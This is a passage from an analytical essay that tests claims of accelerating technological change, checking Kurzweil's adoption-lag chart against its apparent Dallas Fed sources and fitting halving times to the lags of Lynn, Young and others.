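Another lag list of the period, which does not appear in Toffler's chapter, runs from 112 years for photography to five for the transistor. It has the same problem with starting dates. The 112-year figure matches the time between 1727, the traditional date for Johann Heinrich Schulze's discovery that light darkens silver salts, and 1839, when the French government made Louis Daguerre's process public. The photography lag therefore seems to be counted from the discovery of a chemical effect, long before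 any camera could record a picture. The equivalent for the transistor might be Ferdinand Braun's observation in 1874 that some crystals conduct electricity better in one direction than in the other. Counting from then to the silicon transistor of 1954 gives 80 years. The five-year figure makes sense only if counting starts at about the time of the first working device. By that rule, photography also took only a few years, since Daguerre produced his first successful pictures in the late 1830s.

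### Could organized research have shortened the lag?

Toffler's best argument, which does not depend on any of these stories, is that people have invented "social devices" to speed up innovation, though they are no more eager or less lazy than their ancestors. The most important device is a large and growing research and development industry that deliberately works to reduce the lag.

This gives a reason to expect shorter delays in general. Henry Mill had no laboratory to develop his idea in and no company looking for new machines to sell. By the 1960s, large firms employed scientists who followed research in their field and looked for results their employers could use. Their work should mainly shorten the time between a discovery and the decision to develop it, which is where Lynn found nearly all of the reduction. The agreement is encouraging, but it is far from proof because Lynn's sample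 included so few innovations.

The same argument should apply to the development period, since the research department has the most control over a project once the firm has committed money to it. Yet Lynn's averages for this period fell by only about two years over half a century in which industrial laboratories grew from a novelty to a major employer. Perhaps firms used their new capacity to take on harder projects. A jet airliner needs more testing than a vacuum cleaner, so better organization might only have kept development time from growing.

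The argument also does not imply that lags will keep shrinking. An industry's first laboratory may save many more years than the next expansion. Suppose each doubling of research staff cuts the lag by a quarter. A firm with 100 researchers and a lag of 16 years would need 200 researchers to bring it down to 12 years, 400 to reach nine and 800 to get below seven. It would have to keep doubling its staff to keep cutting the lag by the same percentage. American research spending grew very fast in the 1950s, but it was already falling as a share of national output by the time Toffler published.

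The Commission pointed to much the same causes as Toffler. It credited higher spending on research, longer education, urbanization and better communications with "spectacular accomplishments in science and engineering". But it rejected both the belief that the United States was about to have more productive capacity than its economic institutions could handle and the complacent view that technology raised no serious social problems.

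The sociologist Daniel Bell, whose work Toffler knew well and cites several times, signed that report, which concluded that technological change had sped up without any sharp break. His signature does not settle what he thought about innovation lags, since the members declared only general agreement with the report, not with every finding. He was also not simply an opponent of Toffler's view. Toffler describes Bell's "post-industrial" society as one in which technology is at least potentially capable of self-sustaining growth, which is close to the idea of a cycle that feeds on itself.

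The Commission and Toffler drew very different lessons for policy. In an introduction written at the other members' request, the Commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, ruled out deliberately slowing technological progress and said the task was to direct it toward human needs. Toffler also wanted people to direct technology, and ended his book by proposing citizens' assemblies to choose long-term social goals. But he thought the most urgent need was to halt what he called the runaway acceleration. If the lag between discovery and use still averaged 14 years, as it did for Lynn's latest group, there was more time to hold those assemblies than his chapter on acceleration suggests.

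## What does Kurzweil's adoption chart show, and where do its numbers come from?

Ray Kurzweil's chart "Mass Use of Inventions", on page 50 of *The Singularity Is Near*, plots the date of each invention against the number of years until a quarter of the US population used it, with the years on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil makes the same form of argument as *Future Shock* but with different data. He uses a single diffusion lag, where Toffler had combined two intervals from separate studies, and his notes on the chart do not mention Toffler, Lynn or Young.

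Those notes contain the arithmetic behind the chart. In them, Kurzweil gives lags of 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio and seven for the web. The other three lags follow from the rates at which he says adoption time fell: 1.0% a year between television and the personal computer, 2.6% a year between the computer and the mobile phone, and 7.4% a year between the mobile phone and the web. Lags of 26 years for television, 16 for the computer and 13 for the mobile phone, with starting dates of 1926, 1975 and 1983, reproduce all these rates.

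Electricity probably belongs with these six inventions. The Economist's *Happy birthday world wide web*, from March 2014, gives the same lags for the telephone, television and the web, and adds 46 years for electricity. According to DeSilver, the magazine's data came from the website for Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil also lists electricity in his note on sources, although his calculations start with the telephone.

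### The Dallas Fed's table

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published most of these numbers eight years before the book came out, in an essay by Cox and Alm dated 19 March 1997. The essay's table covers eleven products. In the table below, the year each product reached a quarter is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Product | Year invented | Years to a quarter | Year reached | A quarter of what? | Kurzweil's lag |
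|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 1919 | Households | 46, in The Economist's version |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1911 | Households | 35 |
| Automobile | 1886 | 55 | 1941 | People aged 16 and over | – |
| Airplane | 1903 | 64 | 1967 | Air miles per person in 1996 | – |
| Radio | 1906 | 22 | 1928 | Households | 31, from 1897 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1952 | Households | 26 |
| Video recorder | 1952 | 34 | 1986 | Households | – |
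| Microwave oven | 1953 | 30 | 1983 | Households | – |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1991 | Households | 16 |
| Cellular phone | 1983 | 13 | 1996 | Registered passenger cars | 13 |
| Internet | 1991 | 7 | 1998 | Households | 7, for the web |

Five of Kurzweil's six lags match the table, or six of seven if electricity is included. Only radio differs, with a lag of 22 years from 1906 in one version and 31 years from 1897 in the other. In both, radio reaches one-quarter adoption in 1928.

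Both starting dates have some basis. Guglielmo Marconi received a British patent for wireless telegraphy in 1897 and founded a company to exploit it. The first broadcast of speech and music is usually dated to 1906. The later date fits the endpoint better, because families in 1928 were buying radios to listen to programs, while Marconi's early customers wanted to send Morse code to ships. The earlier date makes a neater chart, because it gives radio a lag of 31 years and the line falls at every step. Starting in 1906 shortens the lag to 22 years, which means radio spread faster than television did a generation later, and the line rises from radio to television.

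### How Cox and Alm built the table

Cox and Alm argued against economists who thought American growth was slowing. They believed official statistics missed much of what new technology did for people, and they expected a "silent boom" that would improve daily life without showing up in output figures. Their reasons included a large stock of unexploited inventions, products that make other inventions possible, bigger markets, and faster diffusion, which they attributed to quicker communications and more sophisticated consumers. The table illustrates this case with well-known products rather than testing it on a sample chosen by rule.

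Their data came mainly from the Census Bureau, *The World Almanac* and the cellular industry's trade association. These sources count different things, which can change the lag considerably, as the car shows. Americans had about 35 million registered vehicles in 1941 and a population of about 133 million, so the lag of 55 years fits a quarter of all people, including children. But according to the note under the table, the denominator is people aged 16 and over. Vehicles passed a quarter of that number in the mid-1920s, after about 40 years. The country had one car for every four households by about 1919, which would give a lag of roughly 33 years, slightly shorter than the telephone's.

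Cellular phones have the oddest denominator, registered passenger cars, perhaps because many early models were car phones. The data page for Kurzweil's chart of mobile phones, *Estimated U.S. Cell Phone Subscribers*, lists 44 million subscriptions in 1996, about a sixth of the population. Subscriptions reached a quarter of the population in 1998, at 69 million. By the definition on Kurzweil's adoption chart, the mobile phone therefore took 15 years, not 13.

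The personal computer's lag is also too short, judging by Census surveys. About 23% of households had a computer in late 1993, so ownership reached a quarter of households around 1994, after 19 years instead of 16. With both corrections, the last three lags become 19, 15 and seven years. They still fall, and the last drop is steeper than before.

Cox and Alm's projection for the Internet turned out well, since Census surveys put home internet access at about 26% of households in December 1998. Kurzweil had the later data by 2005 and could reasonably use the number. However, household access is not quite the same as use by a quarter of the population. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger 2001), the Census report Kurzweil cites, counts a household as having access if at least one member goes online at home. A family of five therefore counts in full even if only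 one teenager uses the web, but people who went online only at work or school do not count.

The starting dates also mark different kinds of events. Television's date, 1926, is when the first working set appeared, while the mobile phone's, 1983, is when commercial service began in the United States. A Motorola engineer had made a call on a handheld cellular phone in 1973. If that call is the counterpart of the 1926 television, the mobile phone took 23 years to reach the table's 1996 endpoint, or 25 years to reach a quarter of the population, and either lag is about as long as television's. The web's date is also closer to a launch than to an invention. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 and built it in late 1990, but as DeSilver notes, people outside the CERN laboratory could not use it until August 1991. Counting from the proposal lengthens the web's lag from seven years to nine.

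### Did Kurzweil take the numbers from Dallas?

Kurzweil credits the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, for his figures on electricity, the telephone, radio, television and mobile phones. For computers and the Internet he cites Newburger's report, and he also refers readers to "The Millennium Notebook", an item in the 13 April 1998 issue of *Newsweek*. He does not cite the Dallas Fed.

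Some of the agreement could have arisen independently, because everyone who charts American adoption draws on the same Census volumes. *Penetration Rates of Consumer Technologies (1876 - Present)*, which may be the FCC's own chart, shows household adoption of all five technologies for which Kurzweil credits the commission. The chart's compilers relied largely on the *Statistical Abstract* and its historical companion, as did Cox and Alm. Two people who took 1926 as television's starting date and looked up the year when a quarter of homes had a set would get nearly the same lag.

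The mobile phone is harder to explain that way. Kurzweil's own subscription data give 15 years for a quarter of the population and about 12 for a quarter of households. Cox and Alm got 13 by counting cars, and another method would be unlikely to produce that number. This suggests that the Dallas figures reached Kurzweil, perhaps through a magazine. They had a year to circulate before the *Newsweek* item. *Diffusion of New Technologies*, Rob Carlson's post on the synthesis blog about his own book on biotechnology, describes a 1997 *Forbes* article on diffusion lags whose theme, "The Silent Boom", is also Cox and Alm's phrase. Kurzweil's numbers match the table, but this evidence doesn't establish who copied what.

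Carlson drew a more cautious conclusion than Kurzweil from the chart he adapted from *Forbes*. He thought there were too few data to say anything firm about how diffusion lags were changing, though he speculated that they were getting shorter.

### The missing products

Kurzweil's chart lacks four of the Dallas products: the car (with a lag of 55 years), the airplane (64), the video recorder (34) and the microwave oven (30). Each would interrupt the smooth decline, though the car would do so mainly because of its denominator. The airplane's lag is so unlike the others that leaving it out is reasonable. The video recorder and microwave oven are harder to justify leaving out, because Cox and Alm measured them by household, as they did television, and both came later than television but took longer to spread.

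Kurzweil has a defense for leaving out cars and microwave ovens, because he introduces the chart as showing the adoption of communication technologies. He repeated that description in his reply to Washington Monthly shortly after the book came out. Restricting a comparison to one kind of product can improve it, since households buy telephones and ovens for different reasons.

But the category doesn't fit the selection very well. Electricity, if it belongs in the data, is not a communication technology. Most people who bought a personal computer before 1991 used it for writing, games or accounts, and few were connected to anyone else. The video recorder, which records and plays television, belongs on the chart at least as much, and cable television belongs there more. The first American cable systems date from the late 1940s, and cable did not reach a quarter of homes until the early 1980s,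 a lag of more than thirty years. Cable would fall between television and the personal computer by date, and its point would be well above both.

The defense also limits what the chart can prove. If communication technologies are special enough to deserve their own chart, a decline in their lags is evidence about communication technologies, but Kurzweil uses the chart to measure the adoption of new technologies in general.

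Cox and Alm kept the two awkward products in their table. They explained that both spread slowly until microchips made them cheaper, so they also counted from the chip's introduction in 1971, which gives a lag of 15 years. By the table's dates, the microwave oven took only 12 years, since it reached a quarter in 1983. Carlson similarly says that ownership of video recorders soared in the late 1970s as integrated circuits fell in price.

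This is persuasive as history, but it can support the trend only if older products are treated the same way. The car also became cheap only after a later development, Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913. Counting from then, the car took 28 years to reach the table's endpoint of 1941, instead of 55. Widespread air travel similarly depended on the jet airliner. American airlines began flying jets in 1958, nine years before the airplane's endpoint of 1967, so by this method the airplane spread faster than the personal computer. Counting from when a product becomes affordable shortens almost every lag, and shortens the oldest ones most.

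### The numbers in Kurzweil's talks

Kurzweil drew a sharper contrast between old and new when he spoke about the chart. This may have started with the book, because it introduces the chart with two looser comparisons. Kurzweil writes that the telephone took about half a century to reach "significant levels of usage" and the cell phone only a decade. These comparisons accompany two other graphs, of the growth of the American phone industry and of cell phone subscriptions, and neither comparison uses the threshold of a quarter.

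By the following year, Kurzweil was applying that threshold to the half-century figure. Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that a quarter of the US population took half a century to adopt the telephone, while showing a chart that put it at 35 years. In another published talk, Kurzweil (2007) said the telephone took 50 years to reach a quarter of the population and the cell phone took seven. The chart shows seven years for the web and 13 for the cell phone.

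| Source | Telephone | Cell phone | Web | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and notes, 2005 | 35 | 13 | 7 | A quarter of the population |
| Text beside the chart, 2005 | About 50 | 10 | "A few years" | Significant or wide use |
| Talk, 2006 | 50 | "A few years" | 7 | A quarter of the population |
| Talk, 2007 | 50 | 7 | "A few years" | A quarter of the population |

On the chart, the cell phone spread 2.7 times as fast as the telephone, but in the 2007 talk it spread seven times as fast. Neither of the talk's new numbers matches the time it took to reach a quarter of Americans. Telephones were in about 35% of American households by 1920, 44 years after the invention. *Estimated U.S. Cell Phone Subscribers* lists 5.3 million subscriptions seven years after cellular service began, enough for about 2% of the population. Even after the "decade" given in the book, which ends in 1993, the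 share was only about 6%.

These may be slips made while speaking without notes, and they do not change the direction of the trend. The other examples in the 2007 talk are similarly imprecise. Kurzweil says that people did not use search engines five or six years earlier, but AltaVista had opened in 1995 and Google in 1998. All the errors make change look faster, however, and listeners who remembered only the 50 and the seven were left with the impression of a much faster trend than the one he had published.

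### From adoption times to a doubling every decade

Kurzweil uses the chart to put a number on his law of accelerating returns. He had set out the law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) and later condensed it into a few sentences in *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004).

Kurzweil bases the law on feedback, with each stage of technology helping to create the next. In his example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used existing computers to design new ones and automated factories to build them. He argues that this feedback produces exponential growth, and that a second loop raises the growth rate itself, because people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more useful. He reports that the computing power a dollar could buy took three years to double at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years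 in the middle and about one year by 2005.

Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology eventually reaches its limits. He describes its growth as an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then leveling off. Overall growth continues because a new method replaces the old one. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960 transistors had found a market in portable radios, and they went on to replace tubes in computers. Kurzweil calls such a replacement a paradigm shift, and he expects each new S-curve to rise faster and higher than the last.

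Kurzweil measures the speed of paradigm shifts by how long people take to adopt new technologies. He writes that five hundred years ago a new technology such as the printing press took about a century to spread widely, while cell phones and the web took only a few years. When he says that the paradigm-shift rate doubles every decade, he means that adoption times halve every decade. He adds that this rate "parallels the rate of technological progress".

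That parallel is an assumption, and like Toffler's argument, it doesn't show that shorter lags mean lasting acceleration. Kurzweil's feedback loops might connect the two, but the adoption chart contains no evidence about them. It records how quickly people took up certain products, not how many further inventions those products made possible.

Kurzweil stated the ten-year figure before he published the calculation. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), the record of a panel discussion, he says that the paradigm-shift rate doubles about every ten years, and gives the spread of electricity, the telephone and the web as examples. The calculation appears in the notes to the 2005 book and gives a doubling time of nine years.

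Kurzweil gets his nine-year halving time from two products, the mobile phone and the web. Their lags are 13 and seven years and their starting dates are eight years apart, so the lag fell by 7.4% a year, which halves it in nine years. The same calculation for the previous pair, the personal computer and the mobile phone, gives a halving time of 27 years. From radio to the web, the average fall he reports is only 1.6% a year, which halves the lag about every 44 years.

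Kurzweil knows that the rates differ, but he uses the latest because the decline on his chart gets faster with each new product, so the most recent rate should be the best guide to what comes next. He calls this choice conservative because he expects the rate to keep rising. This would be a good argument if the figures for the last pair of products were reliable, but small changes to either one alter the answer. The halving time is nine years on his figures, but it becomes about 11 if the web is dated from Berners-Lee's proposal, or about seven if the mobile phone's lag is corrected to 15 years. The increase in the rate from pair to pair also depends partly on which products are included, since putting the video recorder or cable television between television and the computer would break the sequence.

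The assumed doubling time makes a large difference over a century. Kurzweil concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, the total is about 14,800 years. If it doubles every 44 years, in line with the average decline in his own notes, the total is about 240 years.

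## Do the charts' own numbers show exponential acceleration?

The published lags do get shorter, but much more slowly than Kurzweil's halving every decade. A line fitted to each full set of figures, using only each product's start year and lag, gives a halving time of roughly 40 to 60 years. In the household figures, most of the fall comes from the personal computer, the cellular phone and the Internet.

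### Fitting a line to the lags

Halving a lag lowers its base-2 logarithm by one, so an exponential decline is a straight line when the logarithms are plotted against time. The halving time is the number of years the line takes to drop by one. The standard way to fit the line is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

The six products on Kurzweil's chart have an average start year of 1941.3 and an average logarithm of 4.215. In the table, *a* is the start year minus its average, and *b* is the logarithm minus its average.

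| Product | Start | Lag | Log₂ of lag | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | *a*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 5.129 | −65.3 | 0.914 | −59.7 | 4,268 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 4.954 | −44.3 | 0.739 | −32.8 | 1,965 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 4.700 | −15.3 | 0.485 | −7.4 | 235 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 4.000 | 33.7 | −0.215 | −7.2 | 1,133 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 3.700 | 41.7 | −0.515 | −21.5 | 1,736 |
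| Web | 1991 | 7 | 2.807 | 49.7 | −1.408 | −69.9 | 2,467 |
| Total | | | | | | −198.5 | 11,805 |

The slope is −198.5 divided by 11,805, or −0.0168 a year, so the fitted lag halves about every 60 years (1 ÷ 0.0168 ≈ 59.5). The web alone accounts for more than a third of the −198.5.

A quicker method uses only the first and last products and ignores the four in between. The lag fell from 35 years to seven over 115 years, which is 2.32 halvings, or one about every 50 years. The next table gives the results of both methods for each set of figures. It places Lynn's three averages at the midpoints of his periods (1902, 1932 and 1954.5).

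| Lags | Points | Halving time, fitted line | Halving time, first to last | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn, discovery to first sale | 3 averages | 38 | 37 | 0.98 |
| Kurzweil's chart | 6 | 59 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Cox and Alm, all products | 11 | 57 | 43 | 0.65 |
| Cox and Alm, products invented before 1960 | 8 | 137 | 130 | 0.19 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line explains. It ranges from zero, when the line explains none of the variation, to one, when every point lies on the line. Lynn's R² of 0.98 is so high mainly because each of his points is an average, which hides how much the individual innovations differed.

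In the last row, which covers the products from electricity in 1873 to the microwave oven in 1953, the line explains less than a fifth of the variation, and its slope does not differ significantly from zero on a standard test. The clear trend in the eleven products therefore depends on the three that came after 1970. Even with those three included, the usual 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 37 to 128 years, and it is calculated as if Cox and Alm had drawn their products at random.

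### Why Lynn's halving time looks shorter

Lynn's innovations seem to speed up faster than Kurzweil's products, but most of the difference comes from how Lynn and Kurzweil date each lag. Kurzweil plots each lag against the year it began, while Lynn's periods are based on a later event, either the start of commercial development or the launch.

If the periods refer to the start of development, subtracting the average incubation time from each midpoint puts the discoveries at about 1872, 1916 and 1945, and the first-to-last halving time rises from 37 years to 52. If the periods refer to launches, it rises to 54. Dating Kurzweil's products instead by the year they reached a quarter of the population moves the telephone to 1911 and the web to 1998, and his halving time falls from 50 years to 37. The two sources' halving times agree closely when both use the same end of the lag, but they measure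 different stages of a technology's life, so neither confirms the other.

The note to the table printed by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress adds more uncertainty. If development of the latest innovations began no later than 1950, the midpoint of that group is 1947.5, and Lynn's halving time is 32 years using his own dating.

Young's appliances show the fastest decline. His average fell from 34 years in the older group to eight in the later one, or just over two halvings. The later group has a midpoint of 1949, but the older group is dated only "before 1920". If the older group's midpoint fell between 1900 and 1915, the halving time is 16 to 23 years.

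### Does the lag halve every decade?

The telephone (1876) took 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, and the web (1991) took seven. If adoption times had halved every ten years over the 11.5 decades between them, they would have shrunk by a factor of about 2,900, and the web would have reached a quarter of Americans in four and a half days.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay says that paradigm-shift times are *currently* halving every decade and that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially. He does not claim that the decade rate held for the whole period, and he expects slow progress in the nineteenth century. His looser figures for the distant past also fit this view. In a Computer History Museum talk transcript (2013), he says the printing press took two centuries and the telephone half a century. If the press dates from about 1450, that is two halvings in about 425 years.

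The most recent products are therefore the fair test of Kurzweil's claim, and they come close to it. The computer, the mobile phone and the web give a halving time of 13 years, and the phone and the web alone give his figure of nine. DeSilver notes that Berners-Lee built the web in late 1990. If the web is dated from then, its lag is eight years, and the phone and the web give a halving time of exactly ten years.

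Two products are a poor basis for a rate, however, and a one-year error in each lag can change it a lot. Lags of 14 and 6 years would give a halving time of 6.5 years, while lags of 12 and 8 would give nearly 14 years.

Kurzweil also says the twentieth century contained only about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate of progress is inversely proportional to the adoption lag, one can add up the century's progress from the figures in his chart. Joining the six points and extending the last rate of decline to 2000 gives 23 years. The fitted line, with its halving time of about 60 years, gives 59 years. His estimate is therefore consistent with his chart only if the mobile phone and the web determine the rate of progress at the end of the century.

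A defender could reply that the paradigm-shift rate and adoption time are different things. Households may not buy products twice as fast just because engineers invent them twice as fast, since people still have to earn the money, wait for the wiring and learn to use them. If progress doubled every decade while lags halved every 60 years, each doubling of progress would shorten the lag by about 11%, which is not absurd.

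But with this reply, the chart is no longer evidence that progress doubles every decade. The same lags would fit a doubling every 20 years, or every 60, if adoption responded more strongly to progress. Kurzweil would need a separate measure of progress to choose between these rates, and his notes on the chart contain none.

### How the closing date limits recent lags

Cox and Alm finished their essay in March 1997. A product that had reached a quarter of households by then could have taken at most 22 years if it dated from 1975, 14 if it dated from 1983, and six if it dated from 1991. The recent products in their table could hardly have had long lags, because a slow product from 1983 or 1991 would not yet have reached enough households to be included.

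This limit falls steeply enough to create a trend by itself. If new products in all three years had lags spread evenly from one year to several decades, there would be no acceleration, but the products finished by 1997 would still have average lags of about half the maximum, or 11, seven and three years. Those averages halve about every 8.5 years. The lags of the three actual products fall more slowly, halving about every 13 years.

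Kurzweil had less of an excuse, because by 2005 a product from 1991 could have shown a lag of up to 14 years. The web's seven-year lag was by then an observed result, not a projection. But he included only famous products instead of looking for everything launched in the 1980s and 1990s, so the slow ones were still missing. Some older technologies are missing for the same reason. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and far fewer than a quarter of American homes have solar panels today. The lag for solar panels is already longer than any in Cox and Alm's table, but it can't appear on a chart of completed lags because it hasn't ended.

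Dating the products by when they finished removes this bias. The fitted halving time for the eleven products is then 60 years, about the same as before, but the trend is much weaker, with R² dropping from 0.65 to 0.32. This dating also introduces the opposite bias, because the table starts in 1873 and a product that finished by 1920 could not have taken more than 47 years.

Young's study is more exposed to truncation. If he collected his figures in 1965, an appliance launched in 1955 could show a lag of ten years at most, and one launched in 1959 only six.

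An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose appliances never became any quicker to peak. In every year from 1900 to 1919 and from 1939 to 1959, manufacturers launch appliances that take from one to 67 years to reach peak production, with every lag equally likely, so the true average is always 34 years. A researcher who counts only the appliances that have peaked by 1965 will find an average of about 29 years for the older group and just under 10 for the later one. The measured average falls by two thirds without any acceleration, compared with the 76% fall that Young found.

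Real lags probably varied less than in this example, and someone ought to notice the loss of three quarters of the later appliances. If the true lags had all been close to 34 years, none of the later appliances would have peaked by 1965. Young's list does show that some post-war appliances peaked quickly, but not that quick ones had become more common, since his method could not have found the slow ones.

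Peak production is also hard to identify for recent products. If a product's sales are still growing, its best year so far looks like its peak, and the product may stay in the sample with the wrong lag. A researcher can confirm a peak only by waiting to see whether sales recover, and there was little time to do that for the newest appliances.

### What happens when one figure changes?

Changing any one of Kurzweil's figures has fairly little effect on the fitted line. Each row below shows the result of repeating the calculation after one change to his six products.

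| Change | Halving time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 0.85 |
| Radio takes 22 years from 1906, not 31 from 1897 | 64 | 0.80 |
| Telephone takes 50 years, as in the talks | 51 | 0.90 |
| Computer takes 19 years and mobile phone 15 | 65 | 0.76 |
| Web takes nine years from 1989 | 65 | 0.91 |
| Video recorder and microwave oven added | 65 | 0.59 |
| Web left out | 77 | 0.97 |

The mobile phone's 15-year lag comes from the subscription counts in *Estimated U.S. Cell Phone Subscribers*, and the computer's 19-year lag comes from Census surveys. No change in the table brings the halving time near ten years.

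Radio's start date has little effect on the overall rate, but it matters a lot for Kurzweil's claim that the decline keeps getting faster. If radio's lag is 31 years, the lag falls by about 0.6% a year until television, and faster with each product after that. If it is 22 years, the lag falls by 1.5% a year until radio, then rises by 0.8% a year until television. That leaves a sequence of four products to support extending the latest rate into the future, and three of them were launched within 16 years.

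Adding the video recorder and the microwave oven barely changes the halving time, but it scatters the points more widely, so the line explains 59% of the variation instead of 85%.

Dating those two products from the microchip's introduction in 1971, as Cox and Alm suggest, strengthens the trend. The eleven products then have a halving time of 51 years and an R² of 0.80. This is the best result that a defensible change to the Dallas table can produce, though the change doesn't give the car and the airplane a similarly later start.

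Some researchers avoid the dispute over invention dates. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 durable household goods, measures how long each product took to go from one level of ownership to a higher one.

### Exponential decline, a straight line or a single drop?

A high R² shows that the lags fell, but not that they fell exponentially, because other curves fit so few points just as well.

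Lynn's three averages fit a straight line better than an exponential curve. A lag that shrinks by 4.4 years per decade matches all three to within a tenth of a year. The exponential curve misses one by almost two years, though an error that size means little when each average covers only about seven innovations. A single sudden drop also fits. If the lag was 37 years until about 1931 and 14 years afterward, and three of the middle period's seven innovations came before the drop, the average for that period would be 24 years, as Lynn found.

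These three accounts describe the past similarly but predict very different lags for later innovations. For an innovation of 1990, the exponential curve predicts a lag of about eight years and the single drop predicts 14. The straight line reaches zero in about 1987, so its lag for 1990 is negative, which would mean that products went on sale before anyone had discovered the principle behind them. A straight-line decline therefore has to end at some point, but the 1960s data don't show when.

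Kurzweil's six points have the same weakness. The table compares three shapes by their typical error (root mean square) and the lag they predict for a product launched in 2021.

| Shape | Typical error, in years | Predicted lag for 2021, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, halving every 59 years | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Straight line, falling 2.2 years per decade | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Single drop from 30.7 years to 12 between 1926 and 1975 | 3.7 | 12 |

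The straight line fits best. Fitting the exponential directly to the lags in years, instead of to their logarithms, reduces its typical error to 2.7 years, which is still larger than the straight line's. If lags had halved every decade from the web's seven years, the lag for 2021 would be under 11 months.

A straight-line decline is also a simpler explanation for the downward bend in Kurzweil's chart, because any such decline curves downward on a logarithmic scale. A two-year drop is 6% of a 35-year lag but 29% of a seven-year lag, so equal drops become larger percentage drops as the lag shrinks. The web's lag is about three years below even the straight line, so the decline may really have sped up at the end, though that one point would be the only evidence for it.

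Kurzweil's chart has nothing between television in 1926 and the personal computer in 1975, and data from those years would help show whether the lag fell gradually or all at once. Cox and Alm list two products from that period, with lags of 34 and 30 years, both longer than television's. A single drop after 1953 explains about 70% of the variation in the lags of their eleven products, slightly more than the exponential line does. The comparison slightly favors the drop because its date was chosen after looking at the data, but the table gives no reason to prefer the exponential.

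### The gap between old and recent products

The recent products on these lists spread faster than the older ones. In Cox and Alm's table, the computer, the cellular phone and the Internet all spread faster than radio, the quickest of the eight older products, which took 22 years. This is still true with the corrected lags of 19 years for the computer and 15 for the phone. A random shuffle of the eleven lags would give the three newest products the three shortest lags with a probability of 1 in 165.

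That calculation overstates the evidence for acceleration, because the closing date had already excluded recent products that spread slowly. Changing a few start dates would also change the ranking. Television becomes the fastest product in the table if counted from 1946, and the cellular phone falls behind radio if counted from the handheld call of 1973. Under most reasonable dates, though, the three new products still spread faster than most of the old ones.

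All three also depended on cheap microchips. Either a general acceleration of technology or a collapse in the price of a single component after 1971 would produce a gap like this one. A general acceleration should also have been visible among the eight older products, but their lags show hardly any trend.

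## Do larger studies find that technologies spread faster?

Most larger studies find that technologies spread faster than they used to, but the speed-up is far slower than a doubling every decade. For electrical goods in American homes, the time a product took to spread halved in 34 years. Across countries, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival has halved about every 60 to 100 years. Mobile phone networks since 1990 are the exception, but their figures include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

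### Household goods

Marketing researchers have argued since about 1980 over whether consumer products spread faster than they used to. Most have found that they do, although some work on home appliances found no relation between when a product was launched and how fast it spread. In *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), Christophe Van den Bulte tried to measure and explain the speed-up using figures from 1923 to 1996 for 31 electrical goods.

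A product that reached 5% of American households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, the highest share of households it would ever reach. For a product that reached 5% in 1980, the estimate is 6.9 years.

These estimates come from a logistic curve, a common formula for an S-curve. If m is the year when a product reaches half its ceiling and b is the slope parameter, the share of the ceiling reached by year t is

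F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))).

Going from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 ÷ b years, or about 4.4 ÷ b, where b is the slope. A rise that takes 13.8 years has a slope of 0.32, and one that takes 6.9 years has a slope of 0.64.

Van den Bulte found that the slope rose by about 0.09 a decade, which is linear rather than exponential growth. The slope doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 in the 34 years from 1946 to 1980, and at the same linear pace it would take another 68 years to double again. He also expresses the increase as a compound rate of about 2% a year, which would double the slope again in 34 years. Both descriptions match the estimates for 1946 and 1980, but for a product launched in 2014, the linear one predicts a spreading time of 4.6 years and the compound one predicts 3.5 years.

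He could explain almost all the differences in speed by rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale. Once he allowed for these, no trend over time remained. Households did take up newer goods faster, but these factors can explain that without a general acceleration of technology or the changes in taste that some researchers had suggested.

Technology is part of what made households richer, so a futurist could still credit it for the faster spread of products. But the speed-up would then depend on income, and American income per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, doubling roughly every 35 years. That is much too slow to make products spread twice as fast every ten years.

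The ceilings are the weak point of this method. A product that quickly reaches 90% of a low ceiling counts as fast, even if most homes never own one. For recent products, the researcher also has to estimate the ceiling before sales have leveled off, and an estimate that is too low makes the product seem to spread faster than it does.

### How long do technologies take to reach a country?

Economists who study growth have used much wider samples. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies, from steamships to the Internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average a technology reached a country 47 years after its invention. (The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives 45.)

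Few records show when a technology arrived in a country, so the date is inferred from the shape of the country's usage curve. In the model, the logarithm of usage contains a term proportional to ln(t − τ − D), where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The value of ln(t − τ − D) rises by 2.4 between the first and eleventh years after arrival, but by only 0.18 between the 51st and 61st. A curve that is still climbing steeply therefore indicates a recent arrival.

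For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags, counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, range from 25 to 171 years. The Japanese date is doubtful because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet, and the fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in the fleet's tonnage. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their 1,278 estimates as implausible or imprecise.

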